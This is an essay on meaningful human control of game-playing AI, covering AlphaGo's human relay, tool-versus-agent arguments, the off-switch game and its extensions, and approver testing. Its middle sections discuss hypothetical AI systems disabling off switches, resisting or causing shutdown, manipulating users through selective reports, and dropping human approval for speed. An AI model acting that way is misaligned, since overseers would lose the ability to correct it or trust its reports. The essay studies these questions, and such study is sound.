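# Human Intermediaries and Meaningful Human Control of Game-Playing AI

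## Human roles beside a game-playing AI and what meaningful control means

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go, and won four. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. AlphaGo was software and could not place stones, so a person placed them where it chose. The Korea Times (2016) named him as Aja Huang, DeepMind's lead programmer. According to a report on the website RealKM, Huang sat across the table from Lee, with a monitor beside him that displayed AlphaGo's moves.

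Huang made every physical move for AlphaGo, but hardly anyone would conclude that he controlled how it played. A human act at every step is therefore not enough for human control. It takes some work to say what would be enough, and who in or around that room had that control.

Huang's was one of several jobs that people do beside strong game-playing programs. Others take the program's advice, approve or block its choices, or refuse any involvement with it. The person is now nearly always the weaker player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitively superhuman chess play to 2005, and AlphaGo reached that level in Go about a decade later. Games have clear results, so it is easy to measure whether the person improves them, but this doesn't show whether the person controls the system. Someone who repeatedly vetoes good moves has some control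 but makes the result worse, while a technician who restarts a frozen computer may rescue the game without having any say in how the program plays.

### Four roles

A relay is a person who carries out the system's choices without making any of their own. Huang is the standard example. CIO's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo AI system wins first round* describes the program as playing through a human assistant, who followed prompts on a computer screen.

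When the system acts as an adviser, its client receives a recommendation and then decides what to play. For example, a correspondence chess player is a client if they leave a program running overnight, read its top three suggestions and play a fourth move. An approver has less room to choose, and can only accept the system's proposed move or block it and wait for the next one. An override is a decision by a client or an approver to depart from the system's recommendation. A relay's role doesn't include overrides, so if Huang had placed a stone somewhere other than the point shown on his screen, people would have considered it a mistake or misconduct.

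A refuser decides not to play against, use, or run the system. Refusing affects everything the system would have done, but gives the refuser no say over any particular move.

People who write about automation also sort these arrangements by the order in which human and machine act. With a human in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person may step in. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, uses a US Department of Defense definition that covers the on-the-loop kind. Operators can override an "operator-supervised" system, but it needs no further input from them once it is running. A chess program that plays on an internet server while its owner watches, ready to disconnect it, fits that description. Relays, clients and approvers are all in the loop. Huang was literally in the loop, which suggests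 that the phrase describes little more than the order of events.

### How an engine picks a move, and what a rating predicts

An engine is a program that plays a board game or rates its moves. It searches from the current position by generating possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, building a branching tree of continuations. It cannot follow most branches to the end of the game, so it stops partway and evaluates the position there as a number. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg worked with two chess engines that search and evaluate quite differently. The version of Stockfish they used scored positions in hundredths of a pawn, using rules from human experts. It searched with a method called alpha-beta, which abandons a branch once it is clear that a sensible opponent would never allow it. Leela, an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, uses a neural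 network to estimate the value of a position and searches mostly the branches that look promising. Both engines play the move whose branch comes out best. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also converted Stockfish's scores into estimates of a human player's chance of winning from the position.

AlphaGo was a neural-network program. According to Leiden University (2016), which reported on a lecture by Huang, it learned by analysing human games and by playing against itself millions of times. Its designers had it maximise the probability of winning and ignore the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty points. A person who reads such an estimate on a screen learns how promising the position is but not why, and may not be able to win a position that the engine could.

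Playing strength has its own number, the Elo rating. The gap between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts as one, a draw as a half and a loss as nothing. If the opponent leads by D points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

This gives an expected score of one half when D = 0 and 1/11, about 9 percent, when D = 400. When D = 800, the exponent is 2 and the expected score is 1/101, or about 1 percent. That is roughly one win or two draws in a hundred games, with the rest lost. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the announcement that preceded the match with Lee, reported the program's strength on this scale, based on thousands of games, including some played by the strongest other Go programs.

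The formula predicts the results of whole games in which each side makes all its own decisions. A person rated 800 points below an engine can expect to score about 1 percent against it, but this does not mean that if the person overrides the engine on one move in forty, that override will be wrong 99 times out of 100. The formula also does not measure who controls whom.

### Where the phrase comes from

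"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan about weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, credits the British campaign group Article 36 with coining it. The British government had assured parliament that its weapon systems would always be under human control, but in a 2011 doctrine note its Ministry of Defence wrote that it could be entirely legal for an aircraft to fire based on its sensors alone, without human authorisation. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted the two positions. The group argued that even the most autonomous weapon would have a human setting the parameters of its mission, and that this is not sufficient control.

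The group wanted control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the objectives, the likely effects, and why the system has suggested a particular target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) summarized the point by saying that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. Huang did much the same when he placed stones where the program told him to.

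In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts, Roff and Moyes (2016) assume that people broadly reject a machine applying force with no human control. They also assume that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. For control to be meaningful, they argue, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and the setting it will work in. Someone must act in time and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Roff and Moyes also raise a question that the phrase "meaningful human control" leaves open, which is whether people should control the technology itself or the wider situation in which they use it.

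### Tracking and tracing

These lists are practical but lack a theory of why their items belong together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on the philosophy of free will, in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two requirements. First, the process that led to the action would have responded to strong reasons for doing something else, which a potent drug can prevent. Second, the process was the person's own, which it is not after brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and they derive one condition for meaningful human control from each requirement.

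The first is tracking. A system tracks if its behaviour responds to the human reasons and the facts that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently had the reasons been different. Good results are not enough to show that a system tracks. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

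Suppose a father sets a board-game engine to play against his daughter so that she will learn something, and the engine plays to win. If he instead wanted her beaten as quickly as possible, the engine would make the same moves. So it was never tracking his reason for setting up the game, although the game may have taught her something anyway.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs the system or interacts with it must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately praise or blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for it. The commanders accept the responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is, so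 nobody in either group has both kinds of understanding.

Two consequences matter for games. First, the relevant reasons can belong to designers, programmers or lawmakers rather than the operator, and a person can be in control without being near the event in space or time. Second, the counterfactual test applies to the mechanism, so the person need not have been able to bring about the alternative. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, and other writers argue for a stricter one.

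The structure of this test carries over to Go, but the comparison needs a little care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have *moral* reasons in mind, and activities in which life, bodily integrity or privacy are at stake. The match in Seoul put no one's life at risk, and the reasons that a game-playing system can track are mostly modest ones, such as the wish to win, to teach or to keep to the rules.

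### From two conditions to a list

Engineers soon noticed that tracking and tracing are hard to use as design requirements. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a designer could check. The first is an explicit domain of use that covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a chess engine plays equally well at home, where it is a study aid, and in a tournament player's pocket, where it is a means of cheating. The second is that humans and machine have compatible representations of the task, of who does what, and of one another's limits. The fourth is a record that links the system's actions to human decisions in both directions. People who make a decision should know at the time that they answer for its effects, and anyone who later examines an effect should be able to find the decisions behind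 it.

The third property, which bears most directly on intermediaries, is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Ability here includes skill, tools and time. Final authority on paper is not enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without engaging in the assessment. They also warn against keeping a human around as a scapegoat for when things go wrong. An approver rated 800 points below the engine may not meet this standard, because they can block any move but may have little ability to tell which moves they should block.

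*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) restates most of this. It defines meaningful human control as the combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, so a mere right to operate the system does not count. It emphasizes that people must set the system's goals and be able to reject or alter its output on crucial choices. Liu and Xu concede that the concept still lacks a universally accepted definition, but five requirements recur.

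| Requirement | Who asks for it, and in what form |
|---|---|
| Information | Article 36: the context, the objectives and the reason for each suggestion. Roff and Moyes: the outcome sought, the technology and its setting. Liu and Xu: how the system reaches its decisions. |
| Time | Devitt, quoting Peter Asaro: enough to deliberate. Roff and Moyes: enough to act and intervene. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: time as a part of ability. |
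| Competence | Devitt, quoting Asaro: suitable training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: someone able to grasp what the system can do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: ability at least equal to authority. |
| Power to do otherwise | Roff and Moyes: a capacity to intervene. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: a workable way to overrule the system. Liu and Xu: the power to reject or alter its output. |
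| Responsibility | All of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the person must be in a position to know that others may hold them to it. |

The authors disagree most about whether control requires the power to do otherwise. Article 36 argues in a footnote that choosing to comply with a rule has value only if the actor is free to choose otherwise. Devitt makes a similar point about blame, since a person is not morally responsible if they were coerced or if no one could have foreseen the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider it enough that the whole system of people and machine would have responded to different reasons. A human relay who could not have acted differently fails the stricter test, but the system as a whole may still be under someone's control by the looser one.

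### The relay and the people behind him

Huang's role meets few of the conditions on the list. He needed no information beyond the coordinates of the next stone, and he had time to place it but nothing to deliberate about. The role required no skill at Go or programming, only the ability to read a screen and find the right intersection. He had no authority to play a different move. By the ordering in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, someone with no authority over the choice of moves carries no responsibility for it, so blaming him for a bad move by AlphaGo would be the scapegoating they warn about. He did supply Article 36's positive human action with every move. But a person with no influence can satisfy that requirement about a hundred times in an afternoon, so it cannot ensure much control by itself, which is presumably why the group never proposed it alone.

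This judgment concerns the role, and Huang's own background complicates it. As a lead programmer of AlphaGo, he knew a great deal about the system and had helped build it. Any control he had over it came from his work as a developer, mostly before he sat down at the board.

The developers as a group do much better. They chose the goal, winning with the highest probability, which is the first of the two powers that Liu and Xu require. They could have set a different objective and trained a different player if they had wanted wide margins or gentle games for beginners, so at the level of purpose the system tracked their reasons. They also had information during the games. Chouard (2016), in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, watched the first game beside DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and reports that a technical team was studying AlphaGo's own evaluation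 of the position, which the public could not see. The expert commentators were unsure who was ahead until shortly before Lee resigned, but Hassabis knew. DeepMind had issued the challenge and could presumably have stopped the match by forfeiting, with some embarrassment. The tracing condition also seems to be met. It requires only one person who understood what the system could do and knew that the world would credit or blame them for it, and the RealKM report counts more than a hundred scientists behind the system.

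Being in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. Huang was in the loop for every move, but as a relay he had almost no control. His colleagues were outside the loop and, on several of these accounts, had a good deal of control. Devitt proposes a way to exercise control from outside the loop. Some systems act too fast or too slowly for a person to supervise them usefully as they run, so she suggests that people deliberate beforehand and write down what the system may do, as patients do in advance directives for their medical care. A chess team exercises a small amount of this kind of control when it fixes its engine's openings the night before a game.

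How much control the developers had still depends on a question that Roff and Moyes left open, which is what the control should be over. The developers had plenty of control over the match, but it is hard to find anyone who controlled the single moves. The developers could not say in advance where AlphaGo would play next, and Chouard describes the technical team watching its evaluation, not steering it. Article 36 insisted on control over the individual attack because it did not think that setting a mission's parameters was enough. For Go, control over the match seems good enough because a single stone harms nobody, but that would be a much more lenient standard for a system whose every move could hurt someone.

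## Theoretical arguments about advice and approval

In Seoul, a person carried out AlphaGo's moves but had nothing to decide. One obvious remedy is to have the program work out and display the best action, then let a person decide whether to take it. Writers on AI safety have argued over this arrangement since the early 2010s. Most of them had far more general systems in mind than a chess engine, but they repeatedly used chess as an example.

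### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for it in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, a program that acts to maximise something. He said nearly all the software he knew of worked as a tool, or easily could. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. He also gave the chess engine Rybka as an example.

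He described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data the program has. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the execution. A chess engine, for example, runs the same search whether it is connected to a playing server, where it sends off its move, or in analysis mode, where it lists its top moves with their scores.

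Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool's report to mislead anyone on purpose, because the tool's instructions don't include maximising anything through the report. He also distinguished tools from "oracles", which have goals of their own and which people hope to confine to answering questions. In his view, a tool doesn't need to be confined because it has no goals. If it could do its job better with more data, it can recommend collecting some.

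The match in Seoul doesn't fit this scheme neatly. AlphaGo calculated a move and a monitor displayed it. This is much closer to Karnofsky's second step for tools than to his second step for agents. AlphaGo played like an agent because everyone had agreed that Huang would put a stone wherever it chose. So whether a program is a tool depends partly on what people have agreed to do with its output, which the code doesn't show. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar point about Google Maps. Many drivers, whom Gwern calls appendages of the tool, act on its routes and so change the traffic it is supposed to describe.

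### What a reviewer can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that reporting to the user sounds trivial but involves much of the difficulty. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, reports that you will lose the game unless you move a pawn, and you ask why. The true answer is a tree of billions of continuations, each ending in a position that the machine has scored by a rule of thumb. You can't read it, so you have to decide whether to trust the move without understanding the reason for it.

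Some recommendations are easier to check than others. If an engine announces a forced checkmate in three moves, a patient club player can go through the replies and confirm it. A sacrifice that pays off twenty moves later is much harder to verify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for the same difference in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Gwern's summary, Bostrom accepts that people can check some of an oracle's answers easily, and can check a random sample of the others with more effort. He worries more that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it simpler to predict. Its definition of staying inside its box might also shift as it learns, and even a perfectly safe oracle would still serve whoever chose to misuse it. Most of these worries hardly apply to a chess engine, which can't choose its questions or simplify the world,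 but misuse does, since players have been caught cheating with phones in the toilet.

Yudkowsky thought that trying to fix unreadable answers by telling the program to recommend only what the user can understand would cause other problems, because the program would then select its reports partly for their effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports, accurately, that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will respond by ending their life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

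That extreme case requires a program that models its user. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's milder version, as Gwern reports it, requires only that the summary leave out the drawback people would have cared about most, or describe the plan in the most attractive way. This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. A summary of a billion lines of play must omit nearly everything, and the program's designers may not have guessed what a particular user would want to know. For example, an engine may display an advantage of a pawn and a half and the best continuation, without mentioning that the advantage disappears unless the player finds six precise moves in a row. The number is right, but a tired player who knew this would have chosen differently.

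Gwern adds that people check less as they come to trust a tool, until they carry out its answers mindlessly. Checking less can be sensible. Suppose an engine makes one mistake in a thousand recommendations and each check takes a minute. An approver who catches every mistake then needs nearly seventeen hours of checking to find each one. If the engine improves to one mistake in ten thousand, finding each one takes about 167 hours. Unless the mistakes are very serious, at some point the approver will reasonably stop checking. They will also get worse at it, as drivers who follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way, so resuming later is less useful than it seems.

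### What a slow approver costs

Most software acts without human approval. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer reallocates its memory without showing a dialogue box, and that a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input. Designers usually leave people out because human advice is too burdensome to obtain or adds too little. He treated chess programs designed to take human advice as exceptions, found mainly where people can do something that machines can't yet do.

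Gwern made the point about cost more exact with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only one part of it gets faster. Let h be the human's share of the total delay, and suppose that the machine's part becomes s times as fast. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

In his case, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay, so h = 0.5. Making the machine ten times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 2, so improving the machine alone can at most double the speed. A rival who removes the person doubles the speed with the old machine and reaches twenty times the original speed with the faster one. That is eleven times as fast as a firm that has the same faster machine but keeps its approver, and each further improvement to the machine widens the gap.

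The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it matters only where rivals compete on speed. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, an hour of human review is almost no disadvantage. In blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game, an hour's review is impossible, and even a few seconds per move could lose the game on time. Gwern applies the argument to mistakes as well as delay, and thinks that in chess played by people with engines, the person eventually became the main source of error. That claim needs to be checked against tournament records.

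Gwern considers another argument more important, that agents become better at working things out, as well as faster at acting on the results, because they can choose which data to learn from, where to direct their computation and when to stop. He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent that gains nothing by acting can learn to just report, so it can always match the tool, and it can do better where acting helps. The proof relies on some stated assumptions about how well the agent learns. Even if those hold, it compares only results. When an agent stops asking for approval, an owner who wants to be able to refuse a plan before it takes effect loses that ability, and the proof doesn't account for this loss.

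### Replies, and how the predictions have fared

Karnofsky had already considered the argument that people will build agents in order to outrace one another. He replied that anyone who does so is ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and would be unlikely to apply the Singularity Institute's theories either. He thought the right response would be security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but he concedes that the pressure Gwern describes exists, and he leaves the problem to whoever enforces those measures. Holding back alone doesn't remove that pressure and has its own disadvantages.

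The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a different reply in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They think humans will face powerful agents with strong AI tools of their own, not unaided as people have been picturing. They distinguish systems with short-term goals, whose work someone can evaluate on its own merits, from systems that plan their own long-term strategies. They then imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other with no people in it.

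They expect the all-AI firm to have no decisive advantage, because companies and countries are chaotic and extra intelligence no longer improves predictions beyond some horizon. They cite Swedish data in which chief executives of large firms had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the army's cognitive tests, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above and earned a third as much. They say an AI adviser must be able to explain how a decision leads to a result that people can interpret, such as how selling at a loss gains market share. An AI chief executive, they argue, would pursue strategies with no such explanation. They compare this to a chess engine sacrificing its queen, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They doubt that sensible boards would follow such a leader blindly.

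The Swedish figures are weak evidence, since they compare people within a fairly narrow range of ability, and pay reflects much besides the difficulty of a job. The argument from chaos is stronger, and it partly answers the argument about speed, because a strategy that takes years to carry out can easily wait a week for someone to read the advice. But it doesn't extend to board games. Barak and Edelman accept that humans are entirely unnecessary in chess and Go, and chess is their own example of a setting where elaborate plans that nobody can explain do succeed. They keep a role for a human chief executive because they think the world is less like chess than people assume.

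In a 2023 online discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one contributor credited Karnofsky with something like an early forecast of the boom in generative AI, since its products mostly answered questions. But the contributor thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning those products into agents as fast as they could. Later developments have strengthened the case for that view. By late 2026 agents are widespread, and engineers at the AI company Anthropic mostly direct and review code that AI has written.

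Gwern was right about the direction, and for roughly the reason he gave. People are still involved, but they have moved from doing the work to approving it, so it matters more how much scrutiny their approval involves. Agents can produce code much faster than a person can read it, so an engineer who approves all of it probably skims or skips some of it.

Karnofsky also changed his mind. He wrote on the Open Philanthropy blog in 2016 that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for explaining why so few experts worried about AI, but that he no longer did. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he later joined Anthropic.

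None of this shows that the engineers have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. DeepMind's developers had this sort of control over the match in Seoul, though not over the moves. However, people can formally retain such rights after losing the ability to use them well.

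### The off-switch game

The arguments so far concern what people gain or lose by keeping the final say. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) instead examines when a machine that could bypass human approval would have an incentive to wait for it. The paper calls the machine a robot, but the analysis applies to any program that proposes actions.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has value U for the person, which may be negative, and not acting has value zero. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain about U.

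Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a person who judges perfectly, the person allows the plan when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by waiting because the person's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

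Now let the judge err at rate e, on good and bad plans alike. The judge wrongly blocks a good plan with probability e and wrongly allows a bad one with probability e, so waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 when e is below 0.4. At 0.4 the robot is indifferent, and above that it does better not to defer. A judge who decides by coin toss yields 1, which is worse than not asking.

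If the stakes are equal on both sides and the robot gives its plan a probability p of at least one half of being good, deferring to the judge is better when the judge's error rate e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan should therefore wait only for a judge who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. The better and more confident a game engine is, the more accurate a person must be for their approval of its moves to improve the results.

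A fairly poor judge can be worth consulting when there is a small chance of disaster, though this rarely arises in a single game of chess. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure, but the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10. Acting now yields 4.5, and waiting yields 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the human's error rate. Waiting is therefore better up to an error rate of about 34 percent, compared with 5 percent when the stakes are equal.

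These results assume that the robot aims at the person's benefit, knows how often the judge errs, faces only one decision, can get further information only from the judge, and loses nothing by asking. Some of these assumptions are demanding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, get the information it wanted and then decide for itself. If waiting lowers the payoff, the speed argument returns in another form. A reduction of 3 leaves a payoff of only 3 with a perfect judge, and the tolerable error rate falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the reduction is more than 4, the robot should not wait even for a perfect judge.

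The equal error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the person errs mostly when little is at stake. They also give a counterexample to unlimited deference, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because what the car should do is clear and the child has little ability to tell when something is wrong.

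A normal chess engine is more like that car than like a humble assistant, because its designers have fixed its goal and it has no uncertainty about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which is certain of the value of its action has no reason to wait for a person who might choose wrongly. An engine in analysis mode waits anyway, because its programmers wrote it to stop there. This is an example of Karnofsky's separation, and it is probably enough for a program that can't rewrite its own interface. But the off-switch game gives no reason to expect a more capable system with a fixed goal to wait too.

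### How robust is the incentive to wait?

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain from waiting as

gain = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is any decision that goes against the robot's own best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections, and it is positive only if, on average, the person's approval rises with the quality of the plan. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they came at random. An approver who allows everything has a responsiveness of zero, and in the worked example, waiting for such a person yields 2, the same as not asking.

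According to the paper, a robot made very uncertain to ensure that it defers to people is not much use, while an overconfident one is hard to correct. This trade-off gets worse as the number of available actions grows.

Later work has mostly narrowed the result. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain system might still not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about a broader class of agents. They suggest that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause a shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the machine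 learn from a person's past choices, which may be noisy. One of their examples is a chess player short of time. In their model, the machine still leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

The most relevant extension for human intermediaries drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking even a perfectly rational person may then be a mistake. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete files on a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. An assistant has code that is compatible with only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on the old system is worth +3, and running new code on the new system is worth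 +5. Old code on the new system fails gracefully (−1), while new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5).

If the assistant always asks, the person has to give the same answer for both kinds of code. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so they agree. The average over all cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. Always asking does worse even though the person makes no mistake, because they can't see what they are approving.

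If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, they would run the code only when it fitted, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. This is the ideal behind Karnofsky's user-friendly summary. But a chess engine's search tree is too large to pass on, and partial communication doesn't always bring people closer to the ideal. In some cases, a limited channel means that the machine defers less under the best joint policy. Giving the person more information of their own can have the same effect.

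This model can apply to chess even though nothing on the board is hidden, because the result of a deep search works much like a private observation. The client has private knowledge too, such as how much risk they want to take today or whether they would rather play a position they understand. There is therefore more reason to rely on the engine to judge the move and on the person to judge what the game is for.

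### When is it reasonable to defer?

The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the same problem from the perspective of the person who receives the advice. It asks how someone should form a belief when a system is reliably better than they are. One answer is preemption, in which the system's verdict replaces the person's own reasons. The main argument for preemption is based on the system's track record. If the system outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion will make you less accurate on average. This argument is very persuasive in the case of a club player advised by a top engine.

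Lange nevertheless rejects preemption. A person who discards their own reasons and receives an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to examine, and a good record encourages them to assume that the system has already accounted for whatever they had noticed. He prefers to treat the verdict as one weighty reason among others. In practice, he still wants people to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

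All four conditions have counterparts in chess. The game may be a variant that the engine was not made for. The engine may be known to misjudge a certain type of blocked position. A second strong engine may prefer another move. Or the player may have noticed that the opponent is exhausted and hates defending. Lange argues that conditions like these give an epistemic reason for meaningful human control, separate from the usual moral one, because someone has to notice when they apply. He also thinks that staying alert for them will keep experts from losing their skill. That seems optimistic, because if the conditions rarely arise, watching for them gives little practice in chess or medicine, and experts may lose the very skill they need to recognise the fourth.

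His account does allow for a defensible form of constant agreement. If none of the conditions arises in a hundred decisions, a person who follows it will defer every time.

### Performance and control

Most of the arguments above concern whether the person improves the result, not whether the person has control. This is true of Gwern's proof and of the off-switch game, in which bypassing the judge is better as soon as the judge lowers the expected value. But an override can lower the expected value and still be an exercise of control. Suppose a chess teacher, playing a demonstration game with an engine's advice, rejects the strongest move because she wants her pupils to see an attack, and then loses. The game went as it did because of her reasons, and she would have accepted the move if she had wanted to win.

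Not every losing override is an exercise of meaningful human control. A player who clicks on the wrong square departs from the engine's recommendation without controlling anything. A player who rejects a move because he has miscounted the pieces has the power to decide but does not understand what he is giving up, so he falls short by the standards of most writers on the subject. The teacher's override qualifies because she knew roughly what she would lose by it and had a reason to accept the loss.

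Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose two people each approve all forty moves an engine proposes. One checked every move against what she wanted from the game and would have blocked several kinds of proposal, none of which came up. The other pressed the approve key each time without considering the move. Their records and results are identical, but the two differ in what they would have done if the engine had proposed something else. Tracking depends on this counterfactual, and responsiveness measures it in the off-switch game.

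How often people were right doesn't reveal it either, and can be misleading. If an engine proposes a thousand moves, ten of them bad, an approver who accepts everything is right 99 percent of the time. A second approver who blocks six of the bad moves but also thirty of the 990 good ones is right only 96.6 percent of the time. Yet only the second can tell bad moves from good, since she blocks 60 percent of the bad ones and about 3 percent of the good ones. Her checking improves the result if letting a bad move through does more than five times as much harm as blocking a good one.

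To tell consent from habit, a tester has to vary what the approver sees. They could plant bad moves among the engine's proposals and compare how often the approver blocks those with how often the approver blocks sound ones. The approver must have some chance of recognising the planted mistakes, or everybody will fail the test, but if they are all gross blunders, passing will only show that the approver is paying some attention. The tester could also announce halfway through that a draw is enough to win the tournament. An informed approver should then begin to refuse risky moves that they would have accepted before. Asking approvers to write down their own move before they see the engine's would show whether they had a view to give up. Thinking time is weaker evidence, because people can also pause out of habit. An approver who knows that someone is planting bad moves will probably look harder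 than one who doesn't, so a good score on an announced test is weak evidence of how carefully they check moves in ordinary play.

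## Match reports of operators and partners who could overrule the machine

In public matches, the only evidence of how much say the people beside the machine had comes from the rules and the few moments when a real decision came up, because nobody plants bad moves to test whether the operator is paying attention. This section examines AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Garry Kasparov's two matches against the IBM chess machine Deep Blue, the 2003 computer chess championship in Graz, and a 2017 Go game in which each side paired a professional with AlphaGo.

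### Seoul, 2016

Aja Huang relayed the moves in Seoul. A reporter's account of the match, *Alphago vs lee sedol go game recap*, describes him playing each move "like a puppet" while the press and members of DeepMind's team watched on a projector screen elsewhere. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* adds that he transferred moves in both directions, so AlphaGo also depended on him to receive Lee Sedol's moves.

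Huang was physically able to interfere with the games. He could have put a stone on the wrong point, reported Lee's move wrongly so that AlphaGo replied to a position that didn't exist, or ended a game by sitting still until AlphaGo's time ran out. There is no sign that he did any of this, and he had little reason to, since he had helped to build the program and presumably wanted it to win.

DeepMind had also automated the decision to resign, so Huang didn't have to judge whether a position was hopeless. In Go, a player who is clearly losing normally resigns, and all five games in Seoul ended that way. According to City AM, Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo resigns once its probability of winning falls below a certain threshold. The threshold was part of the program, so the developers presumably chose it before play began.

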